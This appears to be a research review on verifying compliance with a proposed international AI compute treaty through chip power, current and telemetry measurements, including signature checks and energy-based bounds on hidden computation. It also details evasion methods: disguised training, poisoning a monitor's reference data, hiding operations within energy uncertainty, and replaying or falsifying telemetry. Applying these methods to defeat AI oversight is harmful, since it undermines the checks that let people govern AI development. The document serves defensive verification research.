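Even at 10 megawatts, the records show only that a customer uses a lot of electricity all the time. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that level, and they consider this count probably too low. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. An inspector would need satellite images, company records or a visit to find out which of these customers own AI chips. Still, power records and satellite images can catch different facilities. For example, a data center that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

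By the same rule of thumb, 16 H100s, the proposed treaty's monitoring threshold, would draw roughly 16 kilowatts. That load is too small to identify in utility records. An operator could also hide a much larger load by generating its own electricity, and a hostile government could refuse to hand over the records.

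## Can a chip be checked against its declared work alone?

The detectors described so far look for signs of training. A verifier could instead record a chip's readings while the chip does its declared work, then flag any later readings that differ from those recordings. This method, called a signature check, needs no examples of training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

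Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed this approach because they doubted that a classifier built on the verifier's own chips would work in another country's data centers. The other country might use different software, model designs or even its own chips, in which case its workloads would be unlike the classifier's training data. Imitating permitted work might also be practical. If chips averaged 40 percent utilization in training and 20 percent in inference, an operator who slowed training to 20 percent to match inference would need twice the time or twice the chips, which a government might well accept.

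Under this plan, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs. The inspectors use the code to confirm that these jobs are running, and they record power draw, network traffic and similar measures. After that, the operator only has to keep its chips' readings close to the recorded patterns. The inspectors look at the code again if the readings depart from those patterns or the operator introduces a new kind of job.

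Hidden training would then have to look like one particular job, such as inference on a named model at a given precision on 128 H100s, which is much harder than just not looking like training. Scher and Thiergart expect the pattern to depend little on the text being processed, so inspectors could record a model answering questions about sports without ever seeing it answer questions about national security. They also expect most chips to serve a small number of popular models, which would limit how many recordings are needed.

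Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared work on its own physically secured hardware and records the signatures there, where the operator can't interfere. But the hardware has to be similar enough for its signatures to match those of the operator's chips, and someone may have built a backdoor into it. They also worry that an operator could run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, which would leave time for other work.

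### One chip and 23 hours of current

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a signature check that used readings taken outside the chip, having found no earlier experiment that did so. A current probe on the power cable of one H200 NVL recorded 62 runs, totaling 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 samples per second. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters.

The hypothetical operator had declared decode, prefill and idling. The undeclared runs included ordinary training, work unrelated to AI, and training disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular, adding padding, and lowering the power limit.

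Gargiulo and Kulp had trained their classifier on five-second recordings that each contained a single job. A real verifier would watch a chip for hours, and training might start and stop during that time. Kimpson's longer recordings made it possible to test whether a continuous monitor would raise an alarm, and how soon.

### How the check scores a window

The program cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest then measures how unusual each window is compared with the declared work.

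To build one tree of the forest, the program takes a random sample of recorded windows, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. A window in the middle of a dense cluster takes many splits to isolate, but an unusual window takes only a few. The program sends each new window through 500 such trees and averages the number of splits, *h*. The score is

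score = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *c* is the average number of splits expected for a sample of that size. For the standard sample of 256 windows, *c* is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits to isolate therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes only six scores about 0.67.

Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of declared work. Half were decode, a quarter prefill and a quarter idle, and none were training. Kimpson then set the threshold for raising a flag at 0.629, the 95th percentile of scores on a separate set of 340 windows, half decode and half idle. By construction, 5 percent of those windows, or 17, scored above it.

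The reference therefore consists of the forest recordings and the threshold recordings, and mistakes in the two have very different effects.

### Results with a complete reference

The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference and at least 99.9 percent of the training windows in each of the other classes. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows.

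For the continuous test, Kimpson scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 of them, probably because of the previous episode. For the rest, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

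The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The declared inference lasted about 28 minutes, all of it decode. With so short a test, the true rate of false alarms during decode could be as high as six an hour.

The margin between declared work and training was narrow. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while ordinary training, training alongside inference, and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. One run of training alongside inference came closest to the declared work, with a lowest score of 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the threshold recordings to see how much the threshold depended on chance, the threshold reached 0.641, which is 0.017 below that run's lowest score. With a somewhat different idle recording, part of the run might have passed the check.

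### Loud and silent failures

All of this assumed an accurate and complete reference. Kimpson then damaged the reference in several ways and sorted the resulting failures into loud ones, which set off alarms on declared work, and silent ones, which missed training without setting off those alarms.

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
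| Only decode in both parts | All windows alongside inference flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Only decode in the forest recordings, decode and idle in the threshold recordings | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Hardest run missed completely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| Training makes up 7% of the forest recordings | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No increase in flags | Silent |

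A monitor that fails by raising false alarms is less dangerous than one that fails silently. If inspectors record decode but forget that the operator also declared idling, an idle chip looks suspicious and triggers almost constant false alarms. The monitor is then useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

Adding idle to the threshold recordings stops those alarms but ruins the check. The forest still hasn't been trained on idle windows, so it gives them high scores. They make up half of the threshold recordings, so the 95th percentile falls among them, and the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786. Almost every training window scores below that. With this threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. The higher threshold also hid the fact that the reference lacked prefill, which would otherwise have set off alarms too. An honest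 clerical error can cause all of this.

An operator who does want to cheat can train while the verifier is recording. Kimpson tested this by adding windows of ordinary training to the 340 recordings used to set the threshold. With 18 windows added, training made up 5.03 percent of the 358 recordings. The rule allows the top 5 percent of scores to lie above the threshold, on the assumption that they come from odd moments in honest work. The training windows fill that 5 percent, so the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. The hardest run scores lower than most training, and its detection rate fell from 100 percent to zero.

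Those 18 windows amount to 90 seconds of training, in a set that started with about 28 minutes of honest work. A verifier who reduces false alarms by discarding only the top 1 percent of scores is even more exposed, because four windows (20 seconds) were enough under that rule.

The same effect occurs well beyond AI chips. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that unnoticed outliers in the data used to set a threshold usually reduce both false alarms and the chance of detecting real outliers. By their formula, if those data contain 18 outliers that all score higher than the 340 honest examples, a rule designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate will have a rate of at most about 0.6 percent.

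A verifier can't distinguish a working monitor from a blinded one by counting false alarms. Kimpson's working monitor raised just as few as a blinded one, because the idle recording used to set its threshold happened to score higher than idle did on the test day.

Training in the forest recordings weakens the monitor differently, by lowering the scores of similar training. Fifty windows of ordinary training, about four minutes, were enough to hide a full fine-tuning run that wasn't in the reference, although the monitor still flagged all of a LoRA run. The hardest run was much less affected. Its typical detection rate reached zero only when training made up 60 percent of the forest recordings, presumably because a mixture of training and inference doesn't look much like training alone.

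### What the verifier has to do

The verifier has to make sure that the operator isn't training during the reference recordings. Kimpson's study doesn't show how to do this, because its reference came from the experimenter's own honest runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a plan in which inspectors would read the code, but they acknowledge that it may be hard to know whether the code inspectors are shown is the code running on the chip. Reading the code is also a demanding requirement for a method meant to reduce how much inspectors need to see.

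The recordings also have to cover several days. Kimpson built small references, each from ten windows within about four minutes of one decode run, and tested them on decode from other days. On average, they flagged 29 percent of that decode. They also flagged 11 percent of the remaining windows from their own run, so part of the problem was that ten windows are too few, and the rest came from differences between days.

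The full reference, which used data from several days, performed much better. It flagged 5 of 850 windows across five decode runs on four days, and each flagged window was the first of its run. Idle was less stable. The check flagged 9 percent of idle windows on the day of the threshold recordings and 0.1 percent on the day before. All of these recordings were made within about a week, so it is still unknown how long a signature stays valid.

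Bashari and colleagues suggest cleaning the threshold recordings by examining the highest-scoring items and removing only those that prove to be outliers. Deleting all of the highest-scoring items would also remove some honest data and increase false alarms. A verifier could apply the method by finding out what the chip was running during its most unusual windows. However, the mathematical guarantees assume that nobody chose the outliers maliciously. The method also wouldn't find training in the forest recordings, because its presence there lowers its own scores and keeps it out of the items that get examined.

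The last safeguard is a positive control, in which the verifier runs a known training job on the chip and checks that the monitor flags it. This test easily exposes the monitor whose forest was fitted without idle data, which flagged 0.17 percent of ordinary training windows, while the working monitor flagged 100 percent.

However, a useful control has to resemble the declared work as closely as the disguise it stands for does, which in this case means training that runs alongside inference. Ordinary training scores so high that the monitor still catches it when the threshold rises slightly. After Kimpson added the 18 training windows to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training but missed the hardest run completely.

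The verifier can build the check without examples of disguised training, but needs them as controls to test whether it works, which reduces the method's main advantage somewhat. If an operator invents a disguise that resembles the declared work more closely than any of the controls do, the monitor could detect every control and still miss that disguise.

### Does it do better than a classifier?

Kimpson also trained random forest classifiers, which do learn from examples of training, and applied the same threshold rule to them. All the recordings came from the same chip and probe.

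| Detector | What it learned from | Hardest run detected | Decode wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Declared work, ordinary training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier from separate recordings | 300 short recordings of single jobs | 0.6% | 0% |

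The three detectors that learned from recordings of the declared work all caught the hardest run. The fourth missed nearly all of it and flagged every window of honest prefill. So the advantage seems to come mostly from having recordings of the declared work, and much less from leaving out examples of training. The comparison isn't clean, because the separate recordings used different workloads as well as different sessions. But it fits Kimpson's results with forests trained on the published H200 recordings. One version missed the hardest run, and the other flagged all honest prefill.

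The classifier trained on disguises still did slightly worse than the signature check. It detected only 76 percent of one run with irregular timing, and it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. Its threshold was also fragile, because nearly all the recordings used to set it scored exactly zero. That put the threshold at zero, so a single vote for training among the classifier's 500 trees was enough to flag a window of AI work.

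In return, the classifier's alarms are more specific. On undeclared work unrelated to AI, the signature check was correctly in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip is doing something undeclared.

### The golden warhead

Kimpson compares the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. US-Russian treaties have counted missiles, submarines and bombers rather than warheads. If a future treaty limits warheads, inspectors will have to confirm that individual ones are genuine without learning secret information about them, as Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

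Weapons laboratories have developed two kinds of test for warheads. An attribute test checks for general properties, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead already accepted as real. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and better suited to checking many items of the same type. Scher and Thiergart favor signatures for chips on similar grounds, because they expect most chips to run a few common jobs.

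The practical difficulties are similar too. In *Template Measurement Approach*, a set of slides for a US-China workshop, Tewell (2014) warned that inspectors must choose the match tolerance carefully and control the measurement conditions. They also need a large collection of matching and non-matching items to learn how tight the tolerance can be. A verifier of AI chips has the same needs when it sets a threshold, records on several days and runs positive controls.

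The hardest part is establishing that the first warhead, sometimes called the golden warhead, is real. If it is fake, a later match shows only that the other object is the same kind of fake. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one solution, in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a random launch site and take a random warhead from a missile on active duty. The paper leaves the full problem open because solving it would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Newer designs, such as the one in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), still start from an object that someone has already authenticated.

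The surprise visit is a good idea because a country has strong reasons to put real warheads on its missiles. A verifier could likewise record chips at random moments while they serve paying customers. That would help less, because a warhead is either real or not, while a chip can serve customers and train at the same time, so the recording could contain both genuine inference and hidden training. Inspectors would have to establish that the chip was running nothing else, which is harder than establishing that it was running the declared work. Software also changes far more often than warheads, and each new kind of job needs a new recording.

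### From one small model to a real data center

The experiment covered one chip and one model that was tiny by current standards. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and Scher and Thiergart had whole clusters in mind. Nobody has tested whether a signature check works on a cluster, or with one probe shared among several chips.

Kimpson didn't adapt any of the disguises to the check, so the 99.9 percent isn't comparable with the lowest rates in the earlier studies, where the evader knew the classifier. The recordings also contained no LoRA diluted with inference, the disguise that most reduced detection in both Rahman and Tajdari's tests and Gargiulo and Kulp's. The run that was hardest to detect was so close to the threshold that an operator who could test disguises against a copy of the check might well find one that stays below it.

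The instrument didn't filter out fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate, so they appeared as false slower ones. The effect was negligible during training, when the current is large. During idle periods, the false fluctuations could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real ones in the recorded range. Idle windows largely determined the threshold, so a different instrument might have produced a different threshold.

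The breadth of the declaration may matter most. A single forest accepted decode, prefill and idle, so a verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each job. But these were three activities of one model, and a commercial operator might serve dozens of models under constantly changing demand. The reference would have to include all of them, and each addition could add another workload that hidden training might resemble. A treaty could require operators to declare every job, which would make any undeclared job a violation. It could also limit how many kinds of job each chip may run, though that would reduce operators' flexibility. Kimpson did not test how quickly the reference, or the work of recording it, would grow as the declaration got longer.

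## How much undeclared computation can a power reading rule out?

The detectors described so far identify what kind of work a chip is doing. The proposed treaty sets its limits in numbers of operations, so a verifier also wants to know how much work the chip did. Every operation uses energy, which suggests that a chip's total energy use should limit how many operations it can have done.

Baker and colleagues suggested accounting for a chip's compute by multiplying its power by the operations it does per joule and adding up the result over time. They warned that the operations per joule are hard to determine, so the verifier might get only a "menu of options", with one total if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

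After simulating the facility meter, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much this uncertainty matters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives the hidden-compute bound, β (beta), which is the most undeclared computation that a power reading can't exclude, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. For an A100, β was 1.16 in the worst case, which is more than the machine's full capacity.

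### What one operation costs

A chip computes by switching tiny circuits between two states, and each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. The energy per operation is roughly

energy per operation = *α* × *C* × *V*²,

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuits that take part in one operation, *α* is the fraction of them that change state, and *V* is the supply voltage. Speed doesn't appear in the formula. At a given voltage, a chip that works twice as fast uses twice the power for half the time.

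Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation of matrix multiplication on one A100, using 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The table shows how much each factor changed the energy per operation when the other two stayed the same.

| Factor | Range covered | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 |
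| Data values | All zeros to patterns in which every bit keeps changing | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Data kept in the chip's cache or streamed from main memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Not measured; estimated from a typical range of ±10 percent | About 1.5 |

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. The same amount of energy could therefore power very different numbers of operations.

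Number format matters most because wider numbers need more circuitry. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an operation in NVIDIA's TF32 format took more than twice as much energy as one in a 16-bit format on both the A100 and the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 used about a third less energy than the A100 for the same 16-bit arithmetic, so a verifier would need separate measurements for each chip model.

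Data values affect power because a circuit uses little energy when its state doesn't change. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that energy depends less on the values in a matrix than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that in the 2022 experiment, an A100 drew 67 percent more power multiplying random numbers than multiplying a fixed value, even though it ran 4 percent slower.

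The memory factor was small only because the chip used each number many times after fetching it. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading one byte from an A100's main memory takes about 105 picojoules, or 150 times as much as a 16-bit operation in the matrix units. When decoding ten requests at a time, the chip does only about ten operations per byte, so memory reads alone use about 10 picojoules per operation. With a thousand tokens in a batch, as in prefill or training, that energy falls to about 0.1 picojoules per operation. Kimpson and colleagues likewise expect the memory factor to be much larger for memory-bound work.

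Karfakis and colleagues also compared A100 jobs that took almost the same time and found that their energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6. So neither running time nor energy reliably indicates the amount of work. The number of operations is also ambiguous, because the matrix units process blocks of a fixed size and fill unused space with zeros. In decode with very small batches, the chip can execute 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needs. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the chip executes, because all of them use energy.

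The argument that training on a token takes three times as much energy as reading one assumes that each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose an operator declares some work, and a verifier measures the chip's total energy use over the same period. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't confirm the second assumption, so the verifier would need some other check for that. The total energy then has three parts:

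energy = (declared operations × their average cost) + (undeclared operations × their average cost) + overhead.

Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it computes anything. *Energy Calculus* (2026) gives 40 to 60 watts for an idle A100 and 300 to 400 watts for one under full load.

The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but not the energy per operation or the overhead. Because an honest operator's work might have used a lot of energy per operation, the verifier has no reason to raise an alarm until the total exceeds the most energy the declared work could plausibly have used, plus the highest plausible overhead.

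If the declared work was actually cheap and the overhead was low, the honest total would be well below that level. Undeclared work could use the difference without causing an alarm. Dividing the difference by the lowest possible cost of an undeclared operation gives the largest number of operations it could pay for. Dividing again by the number of operations the chip could do in the whole period gives the first limit:

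energy limit = (*h* × Δ*r* + Δ*P* ÷ *F*) ÷ *u*.

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and Δ*r* is the difference between the most and least energy a declared operation can use. Δ*P* is the uncertainty in the overhead power, *F* is the chip's peak speed in the declared number format, and *u* is the least energy an undeclared operation can use. The energy limit rises with *h* because each declared operation adds some uncertainty.

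Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h* for anything else. If the undeclared work uses a number format that runs *g* times as fast, the second limit is

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *g*.

The bound β is the smaller of the two limits. As declared work increases, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so β is highest where the two are equal.

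### The worst case on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues considered an operator that declares work in a 16-bit format, and they assumed that the verifier can confirm the format. Confirming it removes the largest source of uncertainty. The declared work then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, so Δ*r* is 1.09. The A100's peak speed in this format is 312 trillion operations per second.

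They assumed undeclared work could use 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process up to twice as fast. To find the least energy each undeclared operation could use, they added different amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given too high a figure, because the total includes energy the chip would have used while idle. Each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used 0.51 to allow for measurement error.

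The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts for a cold chip to 96.2 watts for one that had just finished a heavy job. Allowing 5 percent for errors in the readings widened the uncertainty to 41.2 watts.

With these values, the two limits meet when the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. That work would draw between 144 and 287 watts, depending on the energy used per operation. The 143-watt range plus the 41 watts of uncertainty in the overhead leaves 184 watts that the verifier can't attribute. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion undeclared operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The declared work also leaves 58 percent of the time free, which is enough for the same amount of undeclared work if it runs at twice the 16-bit rate.

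The result can exceed one because β measures capacity in the declared format. If a chip spends 58 percent of its time on arithmetic that runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, it does more operations than it could at 16 bits in the whole period.

The bound is lower when the chip has less declared work to hide undeclared work, or less spare time to run it. It is about 0.47 at 10 percent declared use, 0.40 at 80 percent and zero at 100 percent. According to Baker and colleagues, large training runs often reach about half of a chip's theoretical speed. At 50 percent declared use the bound is still 1.0, so an ordinary declared training run would be close to the worst case.

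### How realistic is the worst case?

The 1.16 is an upper limit, and a real operator might not get near it. The calculation assumes that overhead is low and that both the declared and undeclared work use little energy per operation, and perhaps no real job can combine these conditions. The calculation also uses the chip's advertised speeds. In the experiments, the A100 reached 247 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 308 trillion at 8 bits, which would lower the worst case to 0.91.

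Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much computation they could hide on another A100. In one test, a run containing 0.41 machines' worth of undeclared computation used no more energy than the verifier would have to accept from an honest run. Declared work took up about 22 percent of the chip's capacity, and at that level the formula's upper limit on undeclared computation is 0.72 machines' worth. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

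The hidden operations in that test used only 0.54 picojoules each. That is close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing, and about a fifth of what the team later measured for parts of a real language model. At that higher energy per operation, the same total would have been enough for only about 0.09 machines' worth of computation. The test shows that an operator could hide many operations within an energy total, but not that they could hide 0.41 machines' worth of useful work.

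Kimpson and colleagues argue that anyone secretly training a frontier model would very likely use a 16-bit format, because training one with 8-bit integers is impractical. If the verifier can assume this, the hidden work has no speed advantage and uses at least 0.76 picojoules per operation, so the worst case falls to 0.66.

Newer chips may let an operator hide more undeclared computation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion operations per second on a B200 in a 4-bit format that earlier NVIDIA data-center chips lack, and notes that such a narrow format can be accurate enough for inference. If 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit, and everything else is the same as on the A100, the formula gives a worst case of about 1.56.

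### What the verifier could add

A verifier who knows more about the work can put a much tighter upper bound on undeclared computation. Kimpson and colleagues describe this in a series of steps, each of which keeps the earlier conditions and adds another.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What changes in the calculation | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | Starting point | 1.16 |
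| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock setting | Δ*r* falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work consists of measured transformer blocks | *u* rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | Δ*P* falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

In the second step, the verifier runs the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, and measures the energy use directly. A small uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed it was 0.05 picojoules per operation. Also assuming that hidden work uses a 16-bit format lowers the bound at this step from 0.34 to 0.23.

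The third step replaces the operation that uses the least possible energy with a more useful one. Kimpson and colleagues took a transformer block, one of the repeated layers of a language model, from the openly available Pythia-6.9B. They converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text in two configurations. These used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, so each spare joule allows only about a fifth as many operations as before. But the verifier can't confirm that hidden work uses this much energy per operation, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation does. They also didn't measure the backward pass, so the result is not a direct estimate for hidden training.

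The assumption that hidden work uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation helps even a verifier who can't re-run anything. The same formula then gives a worst case of about 0.40.

The last step uses the fact that a working chip can't have overhead as low as a cold one's. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted sensor, the bound would fall to 0.030.

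### The clock problem

Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock setting of the operator's chip. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and the energy used per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The same job can therefore use different amounts of energy at different clock settings.

Kimpson and colleagues put this effect at a factor of about 1.5. A job that uses 2.19 picojoules per operation at the top of the range would then use about 1.46 at the bottom. That leaves two-thirds of the original uncertainty, so re-running the work, which requires the verifier to rebuild the operator's whole job, lowers the worst case only from 1.16 to about 1.

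The factor of 1.5 is an estimate because the team's computing service didn't let them set the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the energy measurements. Operators can set it much lower. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that prefill used the least energy at 950 to 1,050 megahertz on a GPU with a 1,410 megahertz maximum. That paper's rule of thumb is that voltage rises roughly in proportion to clock speed, so each operation would take about twice as much energy at the maximum as at 1,000 megahertz. The estimate of 1.5 may therefore be too low.

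An operator may also choose a lower clock setting simply to save electricity. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered the clocks on H100s during reinforcement learning. In their best case, this cut energy per training token by 28.2 percent and slowed the job by 0.4 percent. Part of the saving came from chips that were waiting for others to finish. An unexpectedly low energy reading would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, and the operator would lose very little speed by producing one.

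A verifier could learn the clock setting in three ways. The chip could report it through a channel that the operator can't falsify, the facility could lock its clocks under the verifier's supervision, or an outside sensor could detect the radio waves that circuits emit at the clock frequency. Kimpson and colleagues write that none of these can currently be deployed.

The outside sensor is still at the laboratory stage. *Kraken* (2026), a study of how to steal AI models by recording a chip's emissions, placed an antenna 25 and 100 centimeters from a single RTX 4090 gaming card and tuned it to the card's core clock. The signal from the card's memory was much stronger than the core clock's. In a data center, the antenna would also pick up emissions from neighboring chips.

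Without one of these methods, 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 are calculations of what a verifier might achieve and not results available today.

### From one A100 to a data center

All the measurements come from one GPU model, the A100. The team repeated the measurements of energy per operation on three more A100s and got results within 2 to 3 percent. The assumed uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules after a re-run is based on this result. Larger collections of chips may vary more. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested most of the GPUs in several large clusters and found that the performance of identical models varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent. They measured speed, but chips that differ this much in speed may also differ in energy per operation. If the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest for chips from different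 manufacturers, the bound after re-running would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The study also measured energy with the A100's own counter instead of an external meter. NVIDIA doesn't publish an accuracy figure for this counter, so the team used the 5 percent given for older chips, which is about the error that Yang and colleagues measured.

A real outside meter would add uncertainty. Depending on its position, it would also record losses in the power supply and perhaps the energy used for cooling. These effects would change the lowest bounds most because those bounds depend mainly on the overhead. By the formula, another 30 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the 0.059 bound to about 0.10.

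Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for a whole facility. Baker and colleagues illustrate one difficulty with an example of two servers. In a given period, the first server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have run A on the first and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations. If it did the reverse, it did 400 operations, enough to produce the declared 100 of each job and leave 200 undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only declarations that assign each job to a server that runs it efficiently.

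A low bound is also less useful when it applies to many machines. If an operator could hide 0.059 of a machine's worth of computation on each of 10,000 A100s, the hidden total would reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two months. At 0.41 of a machine's worth, it would take nine days.

### Why good detectors and a weak bound can coexist

Kimpson flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows from readings of one chip's supply current, and Kimpson and colleagues could usually recognize training from the rhythm of a whole facility's power. These results don't conflict with a bound of 1.16, because they depend on different properties of the power draw than the bound does.

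The bound depends only on total energy. The calculation assumes that the energy per operation and the overhead can change at any moment, so a rise in power could mean more operations or more energy per operation. Under those assumptions, a detailed record of power over time gives no better count of operations than the total does. But the power and clock settings of real chips can change only in certain ways, and Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modeled these restrictions could probably get a tighter bound from the detailed record.

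The detectors rely mainly on patterns over time and relative changes, and some deliberately ignore the overall level. A regular dip in the current can show that a chip is updating a model, but the number of operations between dips depends on the number format, the data and the clock setting, which the dip doesn't show.

A verifier could use both methods on the same chip. An operator would then have to keep the total energy plausible and make the pattern resemble the declared work. That should be harder than doing either alone. Kimpson and colleagues didn't check whether a detector would have flagged the run that hid 0.41 machines' worth of computation.

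## How hard is it to fabricate a coherent false telemetry stream?

All the detection rates reported so far come from true readings. An operator who controls the route from the sensor to the verifier could falsify the readings instead of disguising the work.

The operator could alter only one reading (such as power), replay a genuine recording of permitted work, or synthesize a new stream in which all the readings fit together. A single altered reading is the easiest to detect, because the readings are physically linked. Replay takes little effort, and the result is coherent because the recording came from a real chip. To detect replay, the verifier needs something from outside the stream, such as its own meter or a challenge that can't be answered with an old recording.

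No published experiment seems to have tested fabricated GPU telemetry against a detector. The best evidence comes from how closely genuine readings agree, and from theory on power grids and industrial control, where researchers have studied false readings for much longer.

### How the readings constrain each other

A chip's power depends on its clock speed, its voltage and how much of its circuitry is active:

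power = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f* + static power.

This is the formula for energy per operation with the clock speed *f* added, except that *C* and *α* now refer to the whole chip. Static power is what the chip draws without switching. If the clock slows by 20 percent and the chip stays equally busy in each cycle, switching power falls by 20 percent. If the voltage also drops by 10 percent, switching power falls by about 35 percent in total. A stream in which the clock slows while power stays level therefore needs an explanation.

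*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compares each chip's power with the share of its peak arithmetic speed that training achieved, using almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. A straight line fitted for each GPU model predicted power with an average error of about 10 percent. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size cut the error to about 1 percent, close to the variation between repeats of the same run.

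A verifier who knows these details of a declared job could therefore predict its power closely. However, the 1 percent figure comes from the same runs that produced the lines, and the verifier would also need a trustworthy measure of the job's speed, which none of the nine NVML counters provides. GPU utilization is a poor substitute because, on the one AMD chip tested, it read 100 percent at every batch size.

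Data-center GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. If the power readings average 400 watts over a minute, the total should rise by 24,000 joules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on this total because one-second power averages can't resolve short stretches of decode. Most workstation and consumer cards lack the counter, according to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026). Comparing the total with the power readings could expose a change to only one of them. But both come from the same board, so a false signal from the power sensor could affect both equally.

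### Temperature follows power with a delay

The simplest thermal model, standard in physics textbooks, treats the chip and its heat sink as one lump of metal at a single temperature:

heat capacity × rate of temperature change = power − heat removed.

At a fixed fan speed, the heat removed is roughly proportional to how much hotter the metal is than the incoming air.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the lump needs 300 joules to warm by 1 °C, the air enters at 30 °C, and the heat sink removes 20 watts for every degree above that. The telemetry shows a steady 300 watts and 60 °C. At 60 °C, the heat sink removes 20 × 30 = 600 watts. If the chip drew only 300 watts, its temperature would be falling by (600 − 300) ÷ 300 = 1 °C per second, toward 45 °C. Since the reported temperature is steady, either the chip is drawing 600 watts or something else in the calculation is wrong.

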